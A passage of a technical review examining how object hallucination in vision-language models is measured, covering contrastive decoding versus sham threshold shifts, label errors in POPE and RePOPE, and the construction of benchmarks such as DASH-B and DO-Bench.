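| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 | +0.42 |
| Sham: prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| Sham: yes in close cases | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | +0.35 |

The close-case sham has the highest accuracy. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the prompt alone raised accuracy from 86.7% to 90.2%, also higher than VCD's 89.2%.

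The close-case sham only moves the threshold, so it can't change the model's ability to separate present from absent objects, yet d′ drops from 2.75 to 2.67. d′ assumes equal spreads, which is evidently a little off for this model, and some of VCD's larger drop may have the same cause. Comparing the rates directly avoids this assumption. VCD got about 18 more hits than the close-case sham, but also about 48 more false yes answers.

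The yes rate only partly explains when contrastive decoding helps. Yin and colleagues argue that it helps when it brings a lopsided yes rate closer to 50%. On the random questions for a third collection, A-OKVQA, VCD brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes rate closer to 50%, from 45.1% to 52.0%, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The close-case sham had nearly the same yes rate, 51.3%, and an accuracy of 89.0%. VCD seems to have made the model answer yes more often and also made it slightly worse at the task.

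A model can't raise its score this way when it writes free descriptions, because it doesn't answer yes or no. On that task, again with greedy decoding, VCD increased the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mention at least one absent object, from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### The plausibility cut-off

Contrastive methods also filter out unlikely tokens, which affects scores. Subtraction can promote a token that makes no sense, so the methods first remove every token whose original probability is less than β times that of the most likely token, where β is usually 0.1.

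This rule matters when a model samples, that is, picks its answer at random in proportion to the probabilities. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the image. It gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1 the cut-off is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always gives the correct answer, "no". Whenever the less likely answer has a probability below about 9.1%, sampling with the cut-off gives the same result as greedy decoding.

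Many papers on contrastive decoding use sampling, which is a weak baseline for yes/no questions. On COCO Random, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% with sampling and 87.1% with greedy decoding. Adding the cut-off to sampling, without contrast, gave 85.4%. ICD, which includes the cut-off, also scored 85.4%, with the same yes rate of 39.8%.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding. That is right on GQA Adversarial, where plain sampling scored 75.1%, the cut-off alone 76.3% and VCD 76.4%. On COCO Random, however, VCD scored 87.8%, which is 4.2 points above plain sampling, and the cut-off explains only 1.8 of those points. The rest of the gain seems to come from answering yes more readily. By this report's calculation, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes objects that are present from those that are absent, was 2.16 with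 plain sampling, 2.39 with the cut-off and 2.37 with VCD. The criterion (c), which is lower when the model says yes more readily, fell from +0.51 with the cut-off to +0.18 with VCD.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant

The shams show that a threshold shift can match the scores of contrastive decoding, but they don't rule out that contrastive decoding also does something else. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. VCD changes the difference between the yes and no scores by a different amount for each question. If those amounts carry useful information about the image, replacing them with one fixed number should lower accuracy.

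Adding the best constant to every question raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 85.49% with greedy decoding to 86.86%. VCD scored 85.04% and SID 85.89%. Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant on the same questions they used for scoring, which favours it slightly. But even a constant equal to VCD's average shift gave 86.48%, and the equivalent for SID gave 86.43%. ICD, by contrast, lowered the yes rate from 41.3% to 40.0%, and a constant equal to its average shift scored marginally lower than ICD itself.

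The model had wrongly said yes to 257 absent objects, and VCD pushed 96.5% of those answers further towards yes. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at an early layer could tell present from absent objects well, with an area under the curve of 0.958, so the model did contain the information needed for a better correction.

This internal analysis covers one model from 2023 and one benchmark. The caption results of Bendre and colleagues cover three models, including two from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Neither VCD nor SID did better than greedy decoding on any of the three. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of descriptions containing an absent object was 31.2% with sampling, 28.8% with VCD, 23.5% with sampling and the cut-off alone, and 22.8% with greedy decoding.

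### Do any contrastive methods work?

The developers of VCD, ICD and SID do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism, and work on contrastive methods has continued. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.1 and reports gains on POPE over regular decoding and VCD. Since a sham can also beat VCD, these gains are weak evidence of reduced hallucination. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which proposes a different change to decoding, compares its results with greedy decoding and reports both accuracy and the imbalance in yes answers. This is better practice, though shifting the threshold can also make the yes rate more balanced.

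In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending contrastive methods. They agree that VCD's score on POPE benefits from a stronger tendency to answer yes, but they find that another contrastive method, AvisC, behaves differently. AvisC's degraded input keeps only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, AvisC raised H from 74.36% to 76.02% and lowered F from 8.11% to 7.04%. Moving the threshold for answering yes can't improve both rates at once, so it can't fully explain this result.

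Chen, Li and colleagues also built a test without yes or no answers. The model is given five object names and picks the letter of the one that is in the picture. Each question appears with the options in five different orders, and the model must be right in at least three. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 71.1% without contrastive decoding, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. SID and AvisC also beat the baseline on the three other models tested. VCD did not beat it on any of the four.

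These results count against the claim that every contrastive method works only by making the model answer yes more often. They are weaker evidence that SID and AvisC reduce hallucination, because the baseline used sampling. If the degraded input produces nearly equal scores for all options, the subtraction with α = 1 roughly doubles the gaps between the original scores. Sampling then picks the highest-scoring option more often, much as greedy decoding would (this report's own inference). A greedy baseline on the same questions would show how much of the gain remains.

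### A method that changes both sensitivity and leaning

In *CAST*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B pays more attention to the image when asked to describe it than when asked other questions. Attention heads control which parts of the input the model draws on, and they located 100 whose output best distinguished the two kinds of request. Their method adds rather than subtracts. Whenever the model answers a question, it shifts those heads' output by the average difference between the two kinds of request.

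Unusually, the paper includes full counts for two versions of POPE. These are the counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE Popular:

| | Hits | Misses | False yes answers | Correct no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,360 | 140 | 274 | 1,226 |
| CAST | 1,277 | 223 | 120 | 1,380 |

CAST lost 83 hits and avoided 154 false yes answers. By this report's calculation, d′ rose from about 2.2 to 2.4, and c rose from −0.21 to +0.18. The model became more reluctant to answer yes, and it also seems to have become better at telling present objects from absent ones.

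Whether CAST reduces a bias towards yes depends on the baseline. Li, Ye and colleagues present these counts as evidence that it does, but the baseline in the counts has an accuracy of 86.2%, while the one in the paper's main results, for the same model and version, has 81.88%. The main baseline's accuracy and its F1 of 80.06% imply a yes rate of about 41%, an H of 73% and an F of 9%. CAST's yes rate is about 47%, so it made the model more inclined to answer yes than the main baseline and less inclined than the baseline in the counts. Sensitivity improves against both.

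The close-case sham of Yin and colleagues is a more demanding comparison for CAST. On the same version of POPE with the same model, the sham had an H of 83.8% and an F of 9.2%, while CAST had 85.1% and 8.0%. CAST therefore had about 20 more hits and 18 fewer false yes answers. This advantage is small, and the figures come from two separate studies whose set-ups may differ. Li, Ye and colleagues also chose CAST's settings by trying many combinations on the adversarial version of POPE, which shares half its questions with the popular version. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tuning on test questions.

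## Checking that an absent object is really absent

The false-yes rates in the previous sections are accurate only if every object a test treats as absent really is absent. POPE treats an object as absent when the image has no COCO label for it. But a label can also be missing because annotators overlooked the object, or because the dataset's builders never asked them to look for it.

Some objects in COCO's photographs were never labelled. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) chose 91 kinds of object but released labels for only 80. They left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were ambiguous and hard to label. A photograph of a man in a hat therefore has no hat label, and a tester who took this to mean that there was no hat would count a model's correct answer as a hallucination. POPE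 avoids this problem by asking only about the 80 labelled kinds, but it can still treat an object as absent when the annotators overlooked it.

### How three datasets record absence

COCO's labels are meant to be exhaustive, so annotators looked for all 80 kinds of object in every photograph. Asking 91 questions about each photograph would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues sorted the objects into 11 groups, such as animals. Workers could skip a whole group if they saw nothing from it. Otherwise, they dragged an icon for each kind of object they saw onto one example of it. Eight workers labelled each photograph, and an object counted as present if any of them marked it, although workers at later stages could reject it.

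Lin and colleagues estimate that this procedure found over 99% of the kinds of object present. If each worker has at least a 50% chance of marking an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. This assumes that the workers miss objects independently, which is doubtful for something like a person behind dark glass, whom all eight could easily miss.

Other sources give lower figures. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) puts the average for COCO's labelling interface at 82.1%, and Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) cite an estimate of 83% in *The Open Images Dataset V4*. These figures may describe labelling by fewer people, since Lin and colleagues raised the number of workers to eight after the first version of their paper.

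Kuznetsova and colleagues' Open Images dataset has 19,794 labels, too many for people to check on every image. For the validation and test images, a classifier proposed every label it gave a confidence above 0.5, and people confirmed or rejected each one. A rejected label is a verified negative, because someone looked for the object and did not find it. The dataset treats unchecked labels as unknown. The test images average 8.8 confirmed and 4.5 rejected labels each. Many of the rejections depend on one trained annotator, since Kuznetsova and colleagues used three only for difficult labels.

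Treating the unknown labels as absent would be a serious mistake. Two experts searched 100 of the images for 600 kinds of object and found that only 43% of the kinds present had a label. The share rose to only 59% when they ignored very small or mostly hidden objects.

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) relabelled COCO's photographs with a vocabulary of more than 1,000 kinds of object. Each kind has one set of photographs that contain it and another in which annotators have checked that it is absent. To build the second set, Gupta and colleagues drew photographs at random from those not already in the first, asked up to five annotators about each one, and rejected it if anyone saw the object. They continued until the set contained 1% of the dataset's images. With the 1,230 kinds of object in the first release, this target gives an average of about 12 verified absences per photograph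 (this report's calculation).

Unanimity is stricter than a majority vote and removes most debatable cases, because one annotator who thinks a toy deer is a deer is enough to reject the photograph as a negative. However, LVIS's negatives are mostly easy, since a randomly chosen photograph rarely contains anything like the absent object. Open Images has harder negatives, because each is an object that a classifier wrongly predicted was in the photograph.

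### How hidden objects raise the false-yes rate

Let e be the share of supposedly absent items in which the object is actually present. If the model answers these items as it answers other questions about present objects, it says yes to a share H of them. The measured false-yes rate is then:

measured F = (1 − e)F + eH

Suppose 2.2% of the objects labelled absent are actually in the image (e), the model says yes to 95% of those (H), and it says yes to 5% of the objects that are really absent (F). The really absent objects contribute 0.978 × 5%, or 4.9 percentage points, to the measured false-yes rate, and the mislabelled ones contribute 0.022 × 95%, or 2.1 points. The measured rate is therefore 7.0%, which is 40% higher than the true rate of 5%.

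Even a model that never answers yes for an absent object has a measured rate of eH, here 2.1%. A perfect model also recognizes every present object, so H is 100% and its measured rate is e, or 2.2%. A model could score lower only by missing some of the hidden objects.

This error matters most for good models. With the same e and H, a true F of 20% becomes 21.7%, which hardly affects any conclusion. True rates of 1% and 2% become 3.1% and 4.0%, so a model that makes half as many errors as another appears to make about three-quarters as many.

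The formula probably overstates the effect somewhat. Annotators tend to miss objects that are small or partly covered, and models may miss them too. If the model in the example recognized only half of the objects that annotators missed, its measured rate would be 6.0%.

Annotators can also label an absent object as present. If a share u of the objects labelled present are absent, the measured hit rate is (1 − u)H + uF′, where F′ is the model's false-yes rate on those absent objects. F′ is often much higher than F, because an object that misled the annotator, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, may also mislead the model.

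### What RePOPE found

Neuhaus and Hein measured both kinds of error in POPE. Two people relabelled all 500 photographs and agreed on whether each queried object was present, absent or ambiguous. The resulting labels are called RePOPE.

| POPE's questions | Object present | Object absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer yes (same in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Expected answer no, random version | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
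| Expected answer no, popular version | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| Expected answer no, adversarial version | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| Expected answer no, average | 1.7% | 94.0% | 4.3% |

Labels marking an object as present were much less accurate than those marking one as absent. Annotators had mistaken parsley for broccoli, a mouse and keyboard for a laptop, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. COCO's rule that one worker's mention was enough may have contributed, if later stages didn't catch every mistake. The objects annotators had overlooked were hard to see, such as people in the background, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw.

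Each photograph has more than 70 unlabelled kinds of object, so the 0.3% rate of wrong labels in the random version suggests about one overlooked object for every four photographs (both figures are this report's calculations from the published counts). That would put COCO's completeness between the 83% and 99% estimates, but this is only a rough guide because it rests on five wrong labels.

The popular and adversarial versions have more hidden objects because their questions are about objects that are more likely to be in the image. The popular version uses the most common objects in the dataset that aren't labelled in the image, and the adversarial version uses the unlabelled objects that most often appear alongside the labelled ones.

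The wrong yes-labels also limit how high an error-free model can score on the original test. By RePOPE's labels, such a model would correctly answer no to 139 of the 1,500 yes-questions, so POPE would give it a hit rate of at most 90.7%. Five of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested exceeded that rate. On the random version, an error-free model's F1 would be at most 95.0%, and InternVL2.5-26B already had 94.7%. Differences among the top models on that version partly reflect how often they repeat the annotators' mistakes (this report's calculations).

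### Why false yes answers nearly doubled on the random version

With the corrected labels, most models had almost twice as many false yes answers on the random version. InternVL2.5-26B's count rose from 60 to 111, and Ovis2-4B's rose from 24 to 49. Objects wrongly labeled as absent can't explain this increase, because correcting those labels turns false yes answers into correct ones.

The increase comes from the 139 questions whose correct answer changed from yes to no. Many of these ask about an object that resembles something in the photograph. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to between 51 and 75 of them, or 37% to 54% (this report's calculation). Its false-yes rate on the original random questions was 4%, so adding a small number of much harder questions nearly doubled the total.

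On the adversarial version, the same model's false yes answers fell from 361 to 317. It gained the same 51 to 75 errors as on the random version, but relabelling removed 95 to 119 others because the object was present or ambiguous. So about 26% to 33% of its original "hallucinations" on this version were not clear errors. The gap between its false-yes rates on the two versions shrank from 20 points to 14. Part of the apparent difficulty of adversarial objects therefore came from the labels.

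### Changes in the ranking

Relabelling changed the models' ranking considerably. The table shows averages over the three versions. The false-yes rates and the last column are this report's calculations. The last column keeps the corrected hit and false-yes rates but assumes a base rate of 50%.

| Model | H, POPE → RePOPE | F, POPE → RePOPE | F1 and rank, POPE | F1 and rank, RePOPE | F1 and rank, RePOPE at 50% |
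|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% → 99.0% | 14.4% → 13.9% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 93.0% (8th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% → 94.6% | 5.1% → 5.0% | 90.0% (2nd) | 94.1% (3rd) | 94.8% (2nd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 86.3% → 95.3% | 5.7% → 5.4% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 94.9% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 83.1% → 93.4% | 4.3% → 3.9% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 94.7% (3rd) |

The models that rose had been losing points for correct answers. InternVL2.5-78B tends to answer no, and its misses fell from 254 under the original labels to about 78 under the corrected ones. InternVL2.5-26B answers yes more readily and had only 98 misses under the original labels, so it had less to gain from the correction. At least 89 of those 98 were on questions whose labels were wrong or ambiguous (this report's calculation).

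Part of the change in F1 comes from a shift in the base rate, the share of questions about objects that are present. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, the base rate fell from 50% to about 43%, which lowered F1. At a base rate of 50%, InternVL2.5-26B would still have fallen to 8th place and InternVL2.5-78B would still have risen to 3rd, so the labels themselves account for most of the change in ranking.

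InternVL2.5-26B's fall to 10th place also doesn't mean that it is worse at telling present objects from absent ones. With the corrected labels, its sensitivity (d′) is about 3.4, compared with 3.3 for both InternVL2.5-78B and Ovis2-8B. This small lead is not reliable, because InternVL2.5-26B now misses only about 12 of 1,180 objects and d′ is very sensitive to that number. Its strong bias towards answering yes is clearer, with a criterion (c) of about −0.6, while Ovis2-8B has almost no bias (this report's calculations).

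### People and detectors as checkers

RePOPE's procedure is the most direct way to check absence, since people search the photograph for a particular object, and small things are easier to find when someone asks about them. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* offers some support for this. In cluttered photographs, annotators who named whatever they saw found slightly fewer kinds of object than those who used COCO's interface, which prompted them with groups of objects.

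Human checking has limits too. Neuhaus and Hein report no rate of agreement between their two labellers, so it is hard to know how many labels another pair would change. Lin and colleagues found that even their seven expert annotators often disagreed about whether an object was present. Checking by hand also takes a lot of work for a larger test, especially one that isn't restricted to 80 kinds of object.

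An object detector is a cheaper way to check that an object is absent. It takes an image and the object's name and returns possible locations, each with a confidence score. To confirm absence, the tester needs a low confidence threshold, so that even a weak detection counts as a sign that the object may be present. A high threshold is better for confirming that an object is present.

Lowering the detection threshold makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because it discards absent objects that resemble something in the photograph. A shopping bag, for example, gives a detector some evidence of a handbag, so a low threshold would rule out "handbag" as an absent object for that photograph. Such near misses are among the most useful absent objects for a hallucination test, because models are likely to get them wrong.

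Khayatan and colleagues tried to keep these cases in HalluScope by adding a second check:

1. The detector Grounding DINO searches for the object, with low thresholds of 0.35 for finding any object and 0.4 for matching its name.
2. If the detector finds nothing, the object counts as absent.
3. If its confidence is above 0.6, the object counts as present.
4. In the cases between, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B sees the region that the detector found, along with its own description of the whole image, and decides whether the object is there.

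In one example, the detector labeled a shopping bag "handbag" with a score of 0.598, and Qwen2-VL correctly rejected the label. In another, a real flag scored only 0.408, and Qwen2-VL confirmed it. No single score threshold would have handled both cases, because the false detection scored higher than the real one.

The second check doesn't catch objects that the detector misses completely, because step 2 counts them as absent. The examples show how the method can work, but measuring how often it fails would require a human audit of the finished labels.

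### What the PVFH-Bench audit can rule out

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) checked whether the absent objects in *PVFH-Bench* were really absent. The benchmark has 258 COCO photographs, each paired with a visible object and an absent one that looks similar, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The model Qwen3.5-Plus chose the pairs, with instructions that the second object must be absent from the entire image and the two categories must be mutually exclusive.

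People then checked a sample of 200 test items against the full images. After removing repeats, they found that 113 of the 114 objects labeled absent were absent, and 41 of the 43 labeled present were present. The intervals below are this report's own calculations and use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when errors are rare.

| Label | Valid | Share valid | 95% interval |
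|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 113 of 114 | 99.1% | 95.2% to 99.8% |
| Object present | 41 of 43 | 95.3% | 84.5% to 98.7% |

This is a good result, but the sample is too small to show that the labels are nearly perfect. The result is still compatible with an error rate (e) of 4.8% among the absent objects. At that error rate, a model with a 95% hit rate would have a measured false-yes rate of at least about 4.6%. To be 95% confident that e is below 1%, auditors would need to check about 300 absent objects and find no errors.

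The sample covered all four of the benchmark's question types, including one whose absent objects needn't resemble anything in the picture. Some of the 114 were probably of this easier type, so the audit provides less evidence about the lookalikes than the total suggests.

### When models check tests for other models

HalluScope and PVFH-Bench each used a vision-language model to build a test and then evaluated the same model on it, which could favour that model.

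If Qwen2-VL-7B wrongly detects a handbag in an image during HalluScope's second check, the handbag can't become one of the test's absent objects. This removes some of the questions that Qwen2-VL would get wrong, while keeping those that only other models would get wrong.

The second way is through mistakes in the labels. Suppose Qwen2-VL overlooks a real handbag and the benchmark records it as absent. Another model that detects the handbag is marked wrong, while Qwen2-VL will probably overlook it again and be marked right. In the earlier formula, other models answer yes for a share H of these mislabeled objects, and the checking model answers yes for far fewer, so its floor is lower.

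Qwen2-VL-7B, which was also used to check that objects were absent, had the highest accuracy of the five models on HalluScope's plausible absent objects. Its role in the check may have given it an unfair advantage, or it may simply be a better model. It saw a cropped region and a description during the check but the whole image during the test, which should weaken the link between its two answers. Khayatan and colleagues suggest using several vision-language models as checkers to improve the labels. This would help most if the checkers made different mistakes and none were among the models being tested.

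Qwen3.5-Plus similarly ranked first on PVFH-Bench overall. Wang and colleagues were concerned that their judge, also a Qwen model, might have favoured it, so they had GPT-5.4-mini regrade all the answers. Qwen3.5-Plus remained first. This makes a biased judge an unlikely explanation, but regrading doesn't test for bias in the choice of objects, because the questions stayed the same.

There is some evidence that choosing the objects did not help Qwen3.5-Plus much. When asked directly whether the lookalike object was in the image, it wrongly said yes for about a fifth of the objects it had itself selected as absent, and three other models did better. A single answer from a model is therefore weak verification, since the same model can answer differently when the question changes. A stronger test of bias would be to have a model from another developer choose a second set of objects, and then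 to compare the rankings.

### Objects that are neither clearly present nor absent

Looking more closely at the photograph does not settle some cases, because everyone can see the object and the disagreement is about what the word covers. COCO's annotators sometimes labelled a teddy bear as a bear and sometimes did not. Neuhaus and Hein found the same inconsistency with motorcycles labelled as bicycles and airport vehicles labelled as cars.

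In POPE's adversarial version, 109 questions labeled "no" were ambiguous, compared with 33 that asked about an overlooked object. If all the ambiguous objects counted as present, the share of incorrect "no" labels would rise from 2.2% to 9.5% (this report's calculation). A label error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a rule for counting ambiguous cases.

Neuhaus and Hein removed these questions, which eliminated 207 of the 1,500 questions about supposedly present objects. This is reasonable when the aim is to count clear hallucinations, but it also makes the test easier. More specific wording would keep some of the questions. For a photograph of a teddy bear, "Is there a live bear in the image?" and "Is there a bear or a toy bear?" both have clear answers (no and yes, respectively).

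With a larger vocabulary, more objects have several valid names. Gupta and colleagues point out that a toy deer is both a toy and a deer, a car is also a vehicle, and "rucksack" means the same as "backpack". If annotators give an object only one of its valid names, a test that infers absence from missing labels will treat a model's use of the other names as hallucination. LVIS groups synonyms together and allows an object to have several labels. Open Images marks objects that are only depictions, such as statues and drawings, so a tester can decide whether a bust should count as a person.

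Some disagreements about names are cultural. When an expert reviewed more than 26,000 object outlines in Open Images, only 1.1% had the wrong name. But 86% of the bidet labels were wrong, mostly because annotators had confused bidets with toilets, and 55% of the cello labels were wrong because annotators had confused cellos with violins. A tester whose questions concentrate on a few easily confused objects therefore can't rely on a low average error rate.

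## Choosing which absent objects to ask about

Even after checking the labels, a tester has many absent objects to choose from. If a photograph of a kitchen contains neither a giraffe nor a kettle, a model is much more likely to give a false yes for the kettle. The false-yes rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard objects the tester picked.

Suppose that a share w of the absent objects are hard and the rest are easy. Then:

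F = w × F(hard) + (1 − w) × F(easy)

A model's overall false-yes rate is the average of its rates for each kind of absent object, weighted by that kind's share of the test. On POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-26B's false-yes rate was 4.0% for random absent objects and 24.1% for adversarial ones. By this report's calculations, the same model would have an overall rate of 6.0% on a test with 10% adversarial and 90% random objects, and 20.1% on a test with 80% adversarial and 20% random objects.

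### POPE's three sampling methods

For each photograph, POPE selects three kinds of object that are not labelled in it. The random version picks them at random, the popular version picks the most common ones, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear with the labelled objects.

The popular version uses a short list of objects. Any photograph that contains none of the three most common kinds gets questions about exactly those three, and for other photographs the questions go only slightly further down the list.

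The table gives the false yes answers that Neuhaus and Hein counted for three models, out of 1,500 questions per version.

| Version | InternVL2.5-26B | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Ovis2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 (4.0%) | 67 (4.5%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Popular | 229 (15.3%) | 142 (9.5%) | 74 (4.9%) |
| Adversarial | 361 (24.1%) | 258 (17.2%) | 132 (8.8%) |

InternVL2.5-26B and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral are nearly tied on random objects but 103 errors apart on adversarial ones. Wrong labels explain part of the rise from random to adversarial, but the two models remain 88 errors apart on the adversarial version after relabelling.

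The mix also affects which model ranks first. InternVL2.5-26B has the highest F1 of the 17 models on the random version but ranks ninth on the adversarial version, where Ovis2-8B ranks first. In a balanced test that combined random and adversarial objects, Ovis2-8B would overtake InternVL2.5-26B once about 52% of the absent objects were adversarial (this report's calculation).

### DASH's search for misleading images

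POPE's hardest questions are still limited to 80 common kinds of object and 500 photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, start with the name of an object and search the web for pictures that don't contain it but make a model say it is there. They applied the method to 380 objects:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For "hummingbird", one example is a bird feeder in a lush garden.
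2. One variant, DASH-LLM, searches with these descriptions directly. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each into a generated image. It then adjusts the image until the vision-language model tends to say yes while an object detector finds nothing.
3. Each description or generated image retrieves 20 similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. That makes 1,000 real pictures per object.
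4. The method discards every picture in which the detector's confidence is above 0.1, and every picture for which the model correctly says no.
5. Each remaining picture retrieves 50 more that resemble it, without near-duplicates, and these go through the same two filters.
6. The method groups the resulting pictures into clusters of similar images, which suggest a systematic error and not a one-off mistake.

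For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. Some of the errors are easy to understand, such as PaliGemma reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others are strange, such as a leopard reported in pictures of beads, or a dam that LLaVA-NeXT reported in pictures of cartoon frogs. Rare objects produced more errors than common ones, so a test limited to COCO's 80 kinds of object probably misses many of the worst cases.

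People checked ten of PaliGemma's DASH-OPT images for each object. They found the object in 5.2% of the images and could not decide in another 7.8%, so most of the apparent errors were real.

PaliGemma answered yes for every image found for it, because the search kept only images that produced that answer. When Augustin and colleagues tried 11 other wordings of the question, its yes rate averaged 71.6%, so some of the failures depended on the exact wording used in the search. Models failed less often on images found for a different model. The average failure rate on those images was 60% for the most susceptible model, 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama-3.2-VL-11B.

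### DASH-B and selection on failure

Augustin and colleagues then built a fixed benchmark, DASH-B. They pooled the images found for all three models and kept those on which both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-VL-11B also wrongly answered yes. For 70 objects, two people confirmed the object was absent, which left 1,341 images, 3 to 50 per object. The researchers added an equal number of Flickr photographs in which a person had confirmed the object was clearly visible. The total is 2,682 images, although the paper reports 2,642.

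The table compares DASH-B with the adversarial version of POPE for models from 2024 and early 2025. The false-yes rates were calculated for this report from the two papers' published results.

| Model | False-yes rate, POPE adversarial | False-yes rate, DASH-B | Hit rate, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 6.9% | 39.8% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 24.1% | 42.7% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 7.5% | 49.7% | 97.8% |
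| Ovis2-8B | 8.8% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 4.3% | 59.1% | 96.8% |

GPT-4o-mini did best of all the models listed for DASH-B, with a false-yes rate of 23.0% and a hit rate of 95.7%.

The two hard tests rank the models differently. PaliGemma2-3B has the lowest false-yes rate in the table on POPE's adversarial questions and the highest on DASH-B. InternVL2.5-26B is the worst of the five on POPE and second best on DASH-B. The tests are evidently hard in different ways. A model that avoids saying yes to an absent object that usually appears with those in the picture may still say yes when shown a misleading picture from the web.

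Few results exist for newer models. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested models on 400 DASH-B questions, about half of them on absent objects. InternVL3-14B, from 2025, got 25.5% wrong, while the older Idefics3-8B got 10.5% wrong.

These figures don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because the images came from a search designed to find failures and two further models then had to fail on them. Nobody knows what share of ordinary images would pass those filters, so a DASH-B score can't be converted into an everyday error rate.

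The filters also bias scores against the models used in them. Suppose two equally good models each wrongly answer yes on 5% of images, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the images on which the first model fails, the first model's false-yes rate becomes 100% while the second's stays at 5%.

In DASH-B this affects Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-VL-11B, which Augustin and colleagues chose because they had best resisted the misleading images. Both would have a false-yes rate of about 100%, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking. The researchers sensibly leave them out of the results, though the paper gives their share of correct "no" answers as 1.0 "by design", apparently a slip for 0. They also warn that the results for PaliGemma and the two LLaVA-NeXT models are biased, because the search targeted those models.

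Models that share training data or components with a model used for selection could also be at a disadvantage. This may have hurt PaliGemma2-3B's results. The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems small, since its error on later tests built from DASH-B was on average within three points of the best of 21 models.

DASH-B is still useful for comparing models that were not used to build it, if readers also check the hit rate. Mohammad and Younis found that a model's general tendency to answer yes, measured on other images, predicted its false-yes rate on DASH-B, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across 30 models. The hit rates are less informative because the objects in the Flickr photographs are easy to see and most models recognize more than 90% of them.

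### Choosing objects by a rule

A tester can avoid this bias by choosing hard objects based on the scene rather than on any model's answers. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes that each contain an object that doesn't belong there. They then edited each scene to remove an object that one would expect to find. The setting makes a model more likely to say that the odd object is absent and that the missing one is present, so both kinds of question are hard. Five annotators checked every image.

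Each scene has ten questions. Four are about the odd object and four are about the missing one. In each group of four, one question is worded neutrally and three push the model towards the wrong answer with increasing certainty. The other two questions use closer views of the odd object.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.5% | 19.3% |
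| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 82.0% | 8.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9% | 60.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8% | 44.5% | 2.2% |

The false-yes rates were calculated for this report from the published precision, recall and yes rates. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy, but it answers yes to questions about absent objects almost five times as often as GPT-5.2. It ranks first partly because most of the questions are about objects that are present. If half the questions were about absent objects, the same rates would give GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 88.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 86.6%.

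The published scores also imply that two-thirds of the questions put to the three closed models were about objects present in the image, compared with 60% in the benchmark's design. The closed models' accuracies are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the open models.

These false-yes rates combine the neutral wording with the pressured ones, so they don't isolate the effect of the scene. Most of the images are also synthetic, but Wang and colleagues found similar trends in a small set based on 50 real photographs. Visible traces of editing did not significantly correlate with false yes answers.

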